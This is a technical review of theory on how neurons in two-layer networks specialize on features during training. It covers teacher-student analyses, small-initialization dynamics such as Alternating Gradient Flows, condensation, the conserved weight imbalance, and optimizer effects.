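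Barber and colleagues broke the tie more directly by adding a term to the loss that pushes the student neurons into a fixed order of length, with neuron 1 the longest. In their example with two student neurons, the plateau disappeared. The term causes a problem when all the teacher's vectors are equally long, because it keeps the lengths of the student neurons that must match them unequal. Barber and colleagues therefore suggested adjusting, as training proceeds, how sharply the term responds to differences in length.

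### Surplus neurons

A student with K neurons has L = K − M surplus neurons if its teacher has only M. In Barber and colleagues' example with two student neurons and one teacher neuron, one student neuron matches the teacher and the other shrinks to zero, becoming dormant. The dormant neuron does no harm if the data contain no noise.

Goldt and colleagues added noise of variance s² to the teacher's output. With sigmoidal neurons and output weights fixed at 1, M student neurons still specialize, one for each teacher neuron. The other L behave as if they were learning from teacher neurons whose weights are all zero. They carry no information about the teacher, but the noise keeps disturbing their weights. For small learning rates the final error is

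(s²η/2π) × (L + M/√3)

Each surplus neuron adds 1 to the bracket and each specialized neuron adds 0.58. If the teacher has two neurons, a student with five therefore ends with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. Weight decay didn't reduce this error in any of Goldt and colleagues' experiments. A lower learning rate does reduce it, but training then needs more data. But when Goldt and colleagues reused a small training set instead of drawing new examples, the best students were larger than the teacher.

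The result changes completely when the output weights train too. In one run with five sigmoidal student neurons and two teacher neurons, two of the student neurons aligned with one teacher neuron and three with the other. The output weights within each group added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher neuron. Each group computes a weighted average of several noisy estimates of the same teacher neuron, so the duplicates reduce the effect of the noise. For a single teacher neuron with output weight 1, Goldt and colleagues' formula gives a final error of

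(s²η/2π) × 1/(√3 K)

With five student neurons, this error is about 40 times smaller than with fixed output weights. Sigmoidal neurons with fixed output weights can't share a feature in this way, because two copies of a teacher neuron would produce twice its output. Halving their input weights doesn't fix this, because it also changes the shape of the curve.

Training does not always reach this arrangement. Goldt and colleagues saw large students get stuck for a long time with their neurons unevenly divided among the teacher neurons. An uneven division is only slightly worse than the best one, so the gradient that would correct it is weak.

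The growth of the error with L also depends on using a fixed learning rate and summing the neurons' outputs. Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, averaged the outputs instead, so each neuron takes smaller steps when the layer is wider. If the width grows as N^κ and the learning rate shrinks as N^(−δ), the student can learn a noisy teacher perfectly whenever κ + δ is above zero. When κ + δ is zero, as in Saad and Solla's original setting, the noise leaves a permanent error.

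ReLU neurons behave differently because halving a neuron's input weights exactly halves its output. Two neurons can therefore share a feature even when the output weights are fixed. In Goldt and colleagues' experiments with five ReLU student neurons and two teacher neurons, no student neuron was left idle. The features stayed mixed across the layer instead of settling into a one-to-one match, and the error still grew in proportion to L. When both layers were trained, the error stayed constant as K increased.

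Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, studied ReLU students without assuming Gaussian inputs. He proved that if both layers train and the gradient is zero on every example, then, under mild conditions, each teacher neuron has at least one student neuron pointing in exactly its direction, and student neurons that match no teacher neuron contribute nothing to the output. The proof works because each teacher ReLU puts a kink in the output along a particular boundary in input space, and only a student neuron with the same boundary can reproduce it.

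The theorem doesn't contradict Goldt and colleagues' finding of mixed students. Their teacher was noisy, so the gradient could never be zero on every example, and the student's output weights were fixed, so training could not switch off an unmatched neuron. Tian's analysis also suggests that student neurons first match the teacher neurons with large output weights, while the gradient is still large.

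### Wide layers learn collectively first

Saad and Solla's equations are practical only for narrow layers, because the number of overlaps grows with the square of the width. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) studied layers whose width K grows in proportion to N, with the same number of student and teacher neurons and fixed output weights. They tracked the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap individually.

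Their analysis splits the activation function into Hermite polynomials. The first four are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

The Hermite degree is the highest power in a Hermite polynomial. Any common activation function is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials, and a degree is active if its weight is not zero. For Gaussian inputs the polynomials are uncorrelated, so the error splits into a separate part for each degree.

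The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts, which it can do without any specialization. The linear part depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. The quadratic part depends on the sum of the squares (vₙ·x)², which is the same for many different sets of vectors. For example, (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 give the same sum of squares as v₁ and v₂, although each is an equal mixture of both. A wide student therefore learns a rotated version of the teacher's layer. The overlaps between individual student and teacher neurons stay small, around 1/√N, and follow a bell curve. During the plateau in narrow networks, by contrast, all the student neurons are nearly identical and have sizeable overlaps with every teacher neuron.

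Only degrees above two can tell the student which directions belong to individual teacher neurons. Let p be the lowest active degree above two. Zhou and colleagues estimated how long specialization takes as follows:

1. After the collective phase, an overlap ω between one student neuron and one teacher neuron grows at a rate proportional to ηω^(p−1)/(KN) per example.
2. Each student neuron has K small random overlaps, one for each teacher neuron. The largest is of order √(log K/K). It grows fastest, so it determines when the neuron specializes.
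3. At a fixed learning rate, the time until this overlap becomes large is of order K^(1+p/2)/(log K)^((p−2)/2).
4. Random examples also shrink the overlap, and η has to decrease as the network grows to keep this effect in check. The number of examples then becomes of order K^p/(log K)^(p−2).

If p is 4, doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the number of examples needed by 16, ignoring the logarithms. A single-neuron student learning from a single-neuron teacher needs fewer examples by a factor of about K. In a wide layer, each teacher neuron accounts for only a small part of the output, so its signal is harder to find.

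Zhou and colleagues tested the law for a fixed learning rate (step 3) with p from 3 to 6 and networks of up to K = N = 560. The measured times followed the law closely, even though the researchers kept the learning rate at 0.1 for all network sizes. They attribute this to "quadratic shielding", in which random examples keep disturbing the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, but training corrects these parts before the disturbances can add up. By their estimate, the effect allows a learning rate about 75 times higher for ReLU. The calculation assumes the correction is complete. Measurements of how far the overlaps drift support this assumption but do not prove it.

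### How the activation function shapes the match

The active degrees also determine the kind of match the student reaches. Zhou and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh, which is sigmoidal, and with ELU, which resembles ReLU but curves smoothly down toward −1 for negative inputs. In these simulations, the student and teacher each had 200 neurons and 50 inputs.

| Activation | Active degrees above two | p | How student neurons match teacher neurons |
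| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | even only | 4 | some point the same way, others the opposite way |
| tanh | odd only | 3 | all point the same way in the end, but some student neurons cancel each other for a while |
| ELU | odd and even | 3 | all point the same way in the end, but several may match one teacher neuron at first |

A ReLU student neuron can learn a teacher neuron's direction with the wrong sign because a ReLU computes z/2 + |z|/2. The second term is the same for z and −z, so the higher degrees attract the student neuron equally to vₙ and −vₙ. Its small random overlap with vₙ at the start of specialization decides which one it moves toward. A neuron that ends up at −vₙ is active exactly when the teacher neuron is inactive. It is perfectly specialized as measured by the size of its overlap, but the inputs that activate it would suggest the opposite feature. If the output weights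 are fixed, the student remains in this imperfect state, although Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few extra neurons solved the problem.

With tanh activations, two student neurons that point in opposite directions cancel exactly in the output. This can reduce the error while the other neurons are still poorly aligned, but the pairs separate later. Tanh has no second-degree component, so tanh students also skip the quadratic stage.

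The activation function matters even if one ignores the course of training and asks only which weights fit a given set of examples. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, answered this question with equilibrium statistical physics. Their method considers all possible students at once and gives more weight to those with a lower training error. A parameter β, the inverse of a "training temperature", sets how strongly the error counts. For wide ReLU layers with K = M and far more inputs than neurons, the typical student specializes only if the number of training examples exceeds

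NK × (2π/β + (π − 2)/2)

Even when β is infinite and only the best-fitting students are considered, specialization requires about 0.57 examples per weight. With fewer examples, the typical student has no specialized neurons, and its error on new inputs does not fall as the training set grows. Above this threshold, specialization increases gradually from zero.

In contrast, very wide sigmoidal layers specialize abruptly, as Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik found in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines*. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines*, found that the transition is gradual for two neurons and abrupt for three or more. When the transition is abrupt, a sigmoidal network can remain unspecialized even with enough data for a specialized solution to be better. Afanah and Rosenow's calculation relies on a symmetry assumption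 whose stability they did not check, and it doesn't describe what gradient descent does. But together with the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, it suggests that ReLU neurons can specialize when the student and teacher have the same width. The mixing that Goldt and colleagues observed probably has more to do with surplus neurons than with ReLU itself.

### Gaussian inputs, fixed output weights and a known teacher

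R and Q can replace the weights because the inputs are Gaussian, but real data are not. There is limited evidence that this difference matters little. Goldt and colleagues replaced the random inputs with images of handwritten digits and found the same relation between error and surplus neurons, but a teacher network still produced the target outputs. Tian found specialized and unspecialized student neurons in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, again with a teacher.

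Most of the results also assume fixed output weights. In the five-neuron students, the surplus neurons only fit noise when the output weights were fixed, but averaged it out when those weights were trained. Zhou and colleagues left trainable output weights to future work, so their estimates of when a wide layer specializes may not carry over to ordinary networks. Starting neurons at different weight scales can change how they divide the features. Zhou and colleagues also assume that each example appears only once, and they cite work in which reusing examples lets networks find some directions much sooner.

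An ordinary network has no teacher, so nobody can compute R, which requires the teacher's vectors vₙ. The loss alone doesn't show whether a flat stretch is a plateau before specialization or the end of learning. Zhou and colleagues list how to recognize the stages from the student's own activity as an open problem.

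## Small initial weights: neurons that wake one after another

We can easily measure how well a neuron's output matches the residual, even without a teacher network. When all the weights start very small, this match largely determines which neuron learns which feature, and when. All the neurons start dormant and then become active one at a time or in groups, and the loss falls in steps.

### Fast turning and slow growth

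A small neuron changes direction much sooner than it grows. Take a ReLU neuron whose output weight a is positive and equal to the length of its input weight vector w. Let D be the average of r(x)x over the data, counting inputs that don't activate the neuron as zero. The earlier gradient-flow equations then become dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D. While D stays constant, the overlap c between w and D and the length |w| change at the rates

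dc/dt = |D| (1 − c²)

d|w|/dt = |D| c |w|

The neuron's size appears only in the second equation. If |D| = 1 and the neuron starts at right angles to D, its overlap reaches 0.99 at time 2.6, whatever its initial size. By then it has grown only sevenfold. A neuron that started at size 0.001 has reached only 0.007, and it doesn't reach 1 until time 7.6. One that started at 0.000001 doesn't reach 1 until time 14.5.

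Kunin and colleagues derived the general rule. Suppose that multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a small factor s multiplies its output by s^κ. For a ReLU neuron, κ is 2 because both layers of weights shrink. κ is also 2 for tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero, but it is 3 for σ(z) = z². *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) classifies activation functions by "multiplicity", which is one less than κ. The multiplicity of tanh is 1, and that of x tanh(x) is 2.

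A neuron turns at a rate proportional to |θ|^(κ−2) and grows at a rate proportional to |θ|^(κ−1), so growth is slower by a factor of |θ|. The turning rate is independent of |θ| only when κ = 2. When κ = 3, a tiny neuron also turns slowly, and turning takes up a fraction of the waiting time that does not vanish as the initial weights shrink to zero.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues built this difference in speed into an algorithm called Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), which approximates gradient flow in two-layer networks with small initial weights. It compares dormant neurons by their utility, the average product of the residual and the neuron's output:

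U = average of r(x) a σ(w·x)

AGF calculates the utility from the neuron's direction alone, as if |θ| were 1. The neuron's actual norm then grows at the rate

d|θ|/dt = κ |θ|^(κ−1) U

The algorithm has five steps:

1. All neurons start dormant, so the residual equals the target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns in whichever direction increases its own utility. Dormant neurons barely affect the residual, so they don't influence each other.
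3. The first neuron to reach norm 1 becomes active.
4. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss until it stops falling. A neuron whose weights return to nearly zero during this step becomes dormant again.
5. The error that remains is the new residual. The dormant neurons continue from the directions and norms they have reached, and the contest starts again at step 2. It ends when no dormant neurons remain or none of them can reduce the loss.

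The time at which a neuron becomes active, its jump time, follows from the growth equation. It is the first time at which κ times the integral of U reaches

ln(1/|θ(0)|) if κ = 2, or (|θ(0)|^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2

Suppose two ReLU neurons start with the same norm α and have aligned with two unrelated features, which give them constant utilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Their norms grow as αe^t and αe^(0.8t). The first neuron reaches norm 1 at time ln(1/α), when the second has norm α × α^(−0.8) = α^0.2.

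| Initial norm α | Neuron 1 becomes active | Norm of neuron 2 at that time | Neuron 2 becomes active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 8.6 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.06 | 17.3 |

With smaller initial weights, the neurons become active further apart in time. With α = 0.1, both neurons grow almost together, and the loss curve would show one blurred drop. With α = 0.000001, neuron 2 is still insignificant when neuron 1 becomes active, and the loss curve has two separate drops.

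Smaller initial weights also make differences in starting size less important. Neuron 2 would become active first only if it started more than α^(−0.2) times as large as neuron 1, which is 4 times for α = 0.001 and 16 times for α = 0.000001. When κ = 3, with the same utilities, neuron 2 has grown only about fivefold by the time neuron 1 becomes active, so the gap between them is much wider. But neuron 2 would become active first if it started about 25 per cent larger than neuron 1, however small the initial weights are.

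### Proofs and conjectures

Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF agrees with gradient flow in one case, the diagonal linear network, as the initial weights shrink to zero. In such a network, neuron i receives only coordinate i of the input and contributes uᵢvᵢxᵢ to the output. They showed that AGF activates the coordinates in the same order and at the same times as an earlier algorithm by Pesme and Flammarion, who had derived this limit of gradient flow. The proof confirms the order and timing but not how neurons divide the features, because the architecture assigns each neuron its own coordinate in advance and two neurons never compete for the same feature.

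Kunin and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected linear network learns the relation between inputs and outputs one direction at a time, and their simulations follow the predicted steps closely. For these networks, AGF tracks directions in the hidden layer instead of individual neurons, because mixing linear neurons in any reversible way can leave the output unchanged.

No general proof exists for nonlinear networks. In the best-studied example, modular addition, AGF predicts the order in which a network learns its Fourier features. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to networks that combine a sequence of operations, such as the moves of a puzzle. They proved which feature a dormant neuron aligns with. For the next step, they had to assume that a group of neurons becomes active at once and stays aligned, because one neuron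 cannot represent such a feature alone. No similar theory exists yet for deep networks. Kunin and colleagues also acknowledge that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps.

### Many neurons, few directions

In a wide layer, many neurons turn towards the same few directions. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) explained why in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. At the start of training, a ReLU neuron's D depends only on which training inputs activate it. The inputs therefore divide the possible weight directions into a finite number of sectors, and all neurons in a sector have the same D. A neuron turns towards D if its output weight is positive and away from D if its output weight is negative. As it turns, it may enter another sector, where D is different. It stops turning when it points along the D of its current sector, or in exactly the opposite direction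 if its output weight is negative. Few sectors contain a direction where neurons stop turning, and these directions depend on the data but not on the number of neurons.

Maennel and colleagues trained 200 neurons on five points whose targets alternated between 1 and 0. With small initial weights, the kinks of the ReLU neurons first moved to the training points while the loss barely changed. Then the loss fell, and the network usually connected the points with straight lines. When they multiplied the same random starting weights by a larger factor, the network fit an irregular curve.

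In the limit of tiny initial weights, the directions become relevant in order of decreasing |D|, and training gives the same result as growing the network one neuron at a time. Maennel and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a network that added its neurons one by one. Its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary training when there were many examples, but not when there were few.

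Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, proved the argument as a theorem with explicit bounds. If the initial scale λ is below a threshold that depends on the data, the neurons align within a time proportional to ln(1/λ), while all of them are still small. The theorem excludes a small fraction of neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn. Some neurons die during this phase instead of aligning. In the examples where researchers have worked out the whole course of training, the number of directions is one, two or four.

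### When a needed direction is missing

Early alignment can leave the layer without a direction it needs later. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for a family of three-point datasets. In one, the inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Each neuron also receives a constant input of 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points with a V shape.

Training doesn't find the V. Initially, the neurons with positive output weights have only one direction to settle in, D = (0, 0.7), which puts weight only on the constant input, not the varying one. Each of these neurons that responds to at least one point turns that way and then responds to all three. Together they act as a single neuron, which can only fit a straight line to the data. The best line is flat at 0.7 and leaves residuals of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

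A neuron with a positive output weight that responded only to the rightmost point would now reduce the error, but none is left. Neurons with negative output weights can't reduce it either, because they would have to lower the output at the middle point, and any ReLU neuron that responds there also responds to at least one of the outer points, where the output is already too low. In AGF's terms, the contest ends with the loss still above zero because no dormant neuron can raise its utility above zero.

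Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold for λ doesn't depend on the width of the layer. But the result relies on Boursier and Flammarion's assumption that each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the length of its input weight vector, which prevents the output weight from changing sign. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign, and the network fits all three points. The network also fits them with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs and so lets otherwise dead neurons keep learning, unless the initial weights are even smaller.

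Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that some datasets leave only one direction, and they considered the limit of infinitely small weights too strict. With weights of a realistic size, the alignment phase is shorter, and a few small neurons remain in other directions and can grow later. But Boursier and Flammarion saw training get stuck in a larger example, where the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons although the data required eight. They suspect such solutions may still work well on new data, because the network seems to reach the best fit possible with that many neurons.

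### Groups of near-identical neurons

AGF activates one neuron at a time, but neurons in a wide layer often grow in groups. Competition between neurons separates only those whose utilities differ. Two ReLU neurons aligned with the same feature keep a constant size ratio, as in the first two-neuron example, so smaller initial weights don't remove the duplicate.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou call this grouping condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025). The number of groups usually increases during training, which lets the network represent more complicated functions. In one of their examples, 100 ReLU neurons with initial weights of about 0.0001 learned a function with four kinks. The neurons first gathered in very few directions and later in more, so the layer had few distinct features despite its many neurons.

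Condensation also occurs in other architectures. Chen and Luo analysed it in *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024). Xu and colleagues trained an image network with 32 small filters on handwritten digits, again from very small weights. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the filters had gathered around two opposite directions. In a standard ResNet-18 trained on photographs, Xu's group found clear groups in the last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in the first, so a result for one layer may not hold for another.

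Weight decay can also make neurons condense, even long after they have fitted the data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes training 200 ReLU neurons on four data points for 80,000 passes. The loss fell quickly while the neurons still pointed in many directions. Weight decay then shrank the neurons until their sizes stabilized, and they converged on two directions only after that. A layer that looks varied when the loss levels off may therefore still become highly redundant with further training.

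### Large initial weights

When the initial weights are large, the neurons of a wide layer barely move and roughly keep their initial directions. Tiny changes in thousands of neurons add up to a large change in the output, so the residual disappears before any one neuron has changed much. Researchers call this the lazy or linear regime, because the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights.

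Xu and colleagues summarize two theorems that locate the boundary between the regimes in the limit of infinite width. The theorems concern how much all the input weights together change relative to their initial size. This ratio stays close to zero throughout training on one side of the boundary and grows without limit as the layer gets wider on the other, where the researchers observed condensation. If both layers of weights start with the same standard deviation and the network simply adds up its neurons' outputs, the boundary is where this standard deviation shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that is roughly 0.01.

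By default, software such as PyTorch also draws initial weights with a standard deviation proportional to one over the square root of a layer's size, although size may mean the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons. A network whose layers have similar widths therefore starts near the boundary of the regime that AGF describes, not deep inside it.

Lazy training reliably reaches zero training error, but it learns no new features and may do worse on new data. An intermediate scale is the hardest case to analyse, but Boursier and Flammarion think it may be the best compromise in practice.

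### A prediction without individual neurons

AGF explains the steps in the loss by the activation of individual neurons. However, a theory can sometimes predict the same steps without any neurons. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced the hidden layer with a trainable matrix that rescales the input, followed by all the products of the resulting coordinates and a trainable set of output weights. For Gaussian inputs and simple targets, training then reduces to an ordinary differential equation (ODE) in a few variables. If the target is a single input coordinate, two are enough: the scale a of that coordinate and its output weight b. The loss is

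½(1 − kab)²

where k depends on the activation function and on the variance of the coordinate.

Turnbull and colleagues compared the predictions with real networks of 8,192 neurons. Let z₁ and z₂ be input coordinates rescaled to variance 1. The equation predicted how long the networks took to learn linear and quadratic targets. For example, it correctly predicted that z₁z₂ takes √2 times as long as z₁² − 1 when the original variances are equal. It also predicted roughly when the loss would drop for "staircase" targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂, in which each term builds on the one before. This prediction held even though the neurons in that network had visibly specialized, with some responding much more strongly than others. Steps in the loss are therefore not evidence for any particular division of features among neurons.

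The steps in the staircase results appeared only when one input coordinate had a much larger variance than the next, by a factor of about 1,000 in the two-term case.

The prediction failed for the target z₁² + z₂² − 2. About 500 neurons came to respond far more strongly than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than the equation predicted. Turnbull and colleagues think this group caused the early drop. To test this, they trained a network whose neurons had fixed random weights and shared one trainable rescaling of the input. This network developed no such group, and its loss followed the equation. The result supports their explanation, although they ran each network only once.

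This target is the same in every direction of the plane, and the two inputs had equal variance. So the 500 neurons stood out because their weights were larger, not necessarily because they had learned a different feature from the others.

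## Identical neurons with different weight scales

In the cases so far, neurons took on different features because they started with different directions or sizes. But two ReLU neurons can compute the same function and still learn at very different speeds. Suppose one has an output weight of 10 and an input weight vector of length 0.1, while the other has an output weight of 0.1 and an input weight vector of length 10 in the same direction. Both contribute the same amount to the network's output for every input, because they differ only by the rescaling mentioned earlier, which multiplies a ReLU neuron's output weight and divides its input weights by the same positive number. They learn at different speeds because gradient descent updates the input and output weights separately, and the size of each affects how fast the other changes.

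### The conserved imbalance

The gradient-flow equations for a neuron's output weight a and input weights w are linked, because σ′(z)z = σ(z) for a ReLU. Multiplying the rate of a by a therefore gives the same result as taking the inner product of the rate of w with w. So a² and |w|² always grow or shrink by the same amount, and their difference

δ = a² − |w|²

never changes during training. The residual cancels out of this argument, so δ stays constant whatever the data are and whatever the other neurons do.

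The earlier description of fast turning and slow growth assumed δ = 0. Boursier and Flammarion's condition on the output weights amounts to δ ≥ 0. When δ is positive, a² can't fall below δ, so the output weight can't change sign.

Three quantities now describe a neuron: its coefficient q = a|w|, its direction s = w/|w| and its imbalance δ. The first two determine what the neuron computes, and δ only affects how it learns:

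dq/dt = √(δ² + 4q²) × average of r(x) σ(s·x)

ds/dt = (a/|w|) × the part of the average of r(x) σ′(s·x) x at right angles to s

The square root equals a² + |w|², so the sign of δ makes no difference to how fast the coefficient changes. It makes an enormous difference to a/|w|, which sets how fast the neuron turns. For three neurons with q = 1/8:

| Imbalance δ | Output weight | Length of input vector | Factor for the coefficient | Factor for turning |
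| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +32 | 5.66 | 0.022 | 32 | 256 |
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −32 | 0.022 | 5.66 | 32 | 1/256 |

Given the same residual, the neuron with δ = +32 turns about 65,500 times faster than the one with δ = −32, although both coefficients change equally fast.

### Fast and slow feature learning

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for whole layers in *Get rich quick*. They call a positive δ "upstream", because the earlier weights learn faster, and a negative δ "downstream". Upstream ReLU neurons turn towards useful features quickly even though the weights barely move overall, because a small change is enough to redirect a very short vector. Downstream neurons keep their directions and fit the data by changing their coefficients, much as in the lazy regime. If there are too few of them to fit the data this way, they turn after a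 delay that depends on the size of δ.

In experiments with a wide ReLU student and a narrow teacher, upstream students with small initial weights aligned closely with the teacher's directions and reached the lowest test error. Downstream students showed no alignment, even when the network's initial output was equally small. So small initial weights aren't enough for feature learning if the imbalance is strongly negative. In wide linear networks, by contrast, a large imbalance of either sign makes learning lazy. Turning a ReLU neuron changes which inputs activate it, while a linear neuron responds to every input whatever its direction.

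Kunin and colleagues also tested the idea outside this setting by making the first layer's initial weights smaller. Image networks then learned filters that looked more like edge detectors, and networks trained on artificial hierarchical data needed fewer examples. These experiments rescaled entire layers, but random initialization also gives each neuron its own δ. Kunin and colleagues left open how the spread of these values affects feature learning.

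### One fast neuron among eight

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) varies δ between neurons that are otherwise identical. (In physics, a gauge is a choice of description that doesn't affect the thing described.) The teacher is a single ReLU neuron with coefficient 1. The eight student neurons all start with coefficient 1/8 and the same direction, 45 degrees from the teacher's.

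In the control run, all eight neurons have δ = +32. They stay identical, turn towards the teacher together and finish with coefficients of 1/8 each. In the other run, one neuron has δ = +32 and seven have δ = −32. The neuron with the positive imbalance aligns with the teacher and its coefficient rises to 1, while the other seven coefficients fall to zero. The two networks start with the same function and converge to the same function, but the first ends with eight copies of the feature and the second with a single specialized neuron. Giving the positive imbalance to a different neuron changes which one learns the feature.

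The output weights of the seven losers go to zero, but their input vectors keep a length of about 5.66, so they still respond to half of all inputs. The winner's input vector ends with a length of only 0.18. Inputs that match a neuron's direction therefore activate a loser about 32 times as strongly as the winner. Ranking the neurons by activation would put the seven that contribute nothing to the output above the winner.

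### Why the slow neurons never catch up

A neuron with a negative imbalance can learn the feature if it trains alone. Wang proved that a single student always reaches the teacher, in a time proportional to 1/D for δ = +D and to D for δ = −D, when D is large. In the layer of eight, the fast neuron prevents this:

1. The fast neuron turns towards the teacher while the other seven still point 45 degrees away.
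2. As the fast neuron comes to supply the whole target by itself, nothing is left for the others to contribute, and whatever they still add is an error. The residual pushes their coefficients down. They turn slowly, but they shrink as readily as the fast neuron grows.
3. The loss then falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to D. The slow neurons turn at a rate of at most order 1/D, and only while some residual is left, which is for a time of order 1/D. The total turning still available to them is therefore at most of order 1/D².

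In Wang's measurements with eight neurons and D = 32, the takeover happened at about time 0.7. After that, the slow neurons turned by about a millionth of a radian. In the earlier example with two neurons and one input, the slower neuron kept one per cent of the output, because both neurons computed the same feature and any split between them fitted the target. Here, the slow neurons still point away from the teacher, so the output can match the target exactly only if they contribute nothing.

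### The limits of the proof

Wang proved the result for Gaussian inputs, one teacher neuron and student neurons that start out identical, at an angle greater than zero and at most 60 degrees from the teacher. D must exceed a threshold that grows with the number of neurons. The main theorem uses gradient flow with unlimited data, and Wang extended it to gradient descent with small steps. For students that start almost identical, Wang proved that the favoured neuron reaches the teacher first. In simulations with 512 to 8,192 examples, it did so every time.

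An imbalance of 32 is extreme for neurons with such small coefficients. Ordinary random initialization would rarely make one neuron's output weight 256 times as large as its input vector and do the reverse for all its neighbours. The experiment shows that δ alone can determine how the features are divided, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

Wang's experiments with two features are a little closer to an ordinary layer. The teacher has two neurons with coefficients 1 and 0.8, and the inputs have ten dimensions. The eight students start in different directions with coefficients between 0.15 and 0.25. In each run, two students receive a positive imbalance and the other six a negative one.

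| Students with positive imbalance | Runs in which each learned its own feature, D = 16 | D = 32 | D = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 4, one near each teacher neuron | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 and 3, one near each teacher neuron | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 and 2, both nearer the first teacher neuron | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Students 2 and 3 learned the features even though students 1 and 4 started closer to them. Ignoring random components outside the plane of the two teacher neurons, students 2 and 3 started about 32 degrees from their features, while students 1 and 4 started only 14 degrees away. So a large enough difference in δ can outweigh a better initial alignment, but it doesn't always do so when both fast neurons start near the same feature. In the failed runs, both could stay near the first teacher neuron, so that slow neurons learned part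 of the second feature.

### Weight decay and finite steps

Weight decay of strength λ on all the weights subtracts λa from the rate of a and λw from the rate of w. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and the imbalance now obeys dδ/dt = −2λδ, so

δ(t) = δ(0) e^(−2λt)

Weight decay shrinks the imbalance without changing its sign. With λ = 0.01, the imbalance falls only from 32 to 31.6 by time 0.7, when the fast neuron has already taken over. By time 200 it is 0.6. Moderate weight decay therefore acts too slowly to stop the takeover, though it later erases the imbalance that caused it. It has more effect on a slow neuron training alone, which needs a time of order D to turn. Unless λD is small, much of the imbalance that slows the neuron disappears before it finishes turning.

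Weight decay also shrinks the input vectors of the seven losing neurons, which should leave those neurons dormant instead of strongly active. If the data later contained a new feature, they could probably grow towards it as balanced neurons do. Wang's convergence proof doesn't include weight decay, so it doesn't show whether the original division lasts through very long training.

Finite steps also change δ. For gradient descent with learning rate η, Wang bounds the total change in each neuron's δ by 2η times the initial loss, which is negligible for the small steps in the theorem. Kunin and colleagues note that the large steps and sampling noise of ordinary SGD break the conservation law.

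### Optimizers that depend on the coordinates

The takeover also depends on the training rule. Wang points out that if an update rule respected the rescaling symmetry, networks that started with the same function would compute the same function throughout training, whatever their imbalances. Gradient descent does not respect it, and neither does Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight moves by the same amount. A neuron's turning speed then depends on the length of its input vector but not on its output weight, so Wang's fast neuron would initially turn 256 times faster than the others rather than 65,500 times.

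Adam's equal steps can also lead neurons to learn different features than they would with gradient descent. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU neurons with fixed output weights to separate one cluster of points on the left of a plane from two on the right, one above the other. With gradient descent, all the neurons ended up along the horizontal axis, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. With Adam, they settled in three directions: left, diagonally up to the right and diagonally down to the right.

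Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The vertical part of the gradient is smaller than the horizontal part, but taking the sign discards their sizes, so neurons with positive output weights move diagonally. Whether such a neuron initially points up or down determines which diagonal it takes. The 45-degree angle comes from the coordinate axes, though in their simulation the clusters on the right lie at about 53 degrees. The proof uses a loss whose gradient doesn't depend on the network's output, so the neurons don't compete, and the optimizer alone produces the difference.

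Transformers, the design behind most language models, have a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has no neurons, but one can still look for the optimizer's influence there. Rotating the vector and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the model's function unchanged, so its coordinates shouldn't mean anything in particular. In practice, a few of them take on huge values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates did so in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They ruled out the normalization layers as the cause and made a strong case against rounding errors. The Adam optimizer was the main remaining suspected cause, but they did not test it directly.

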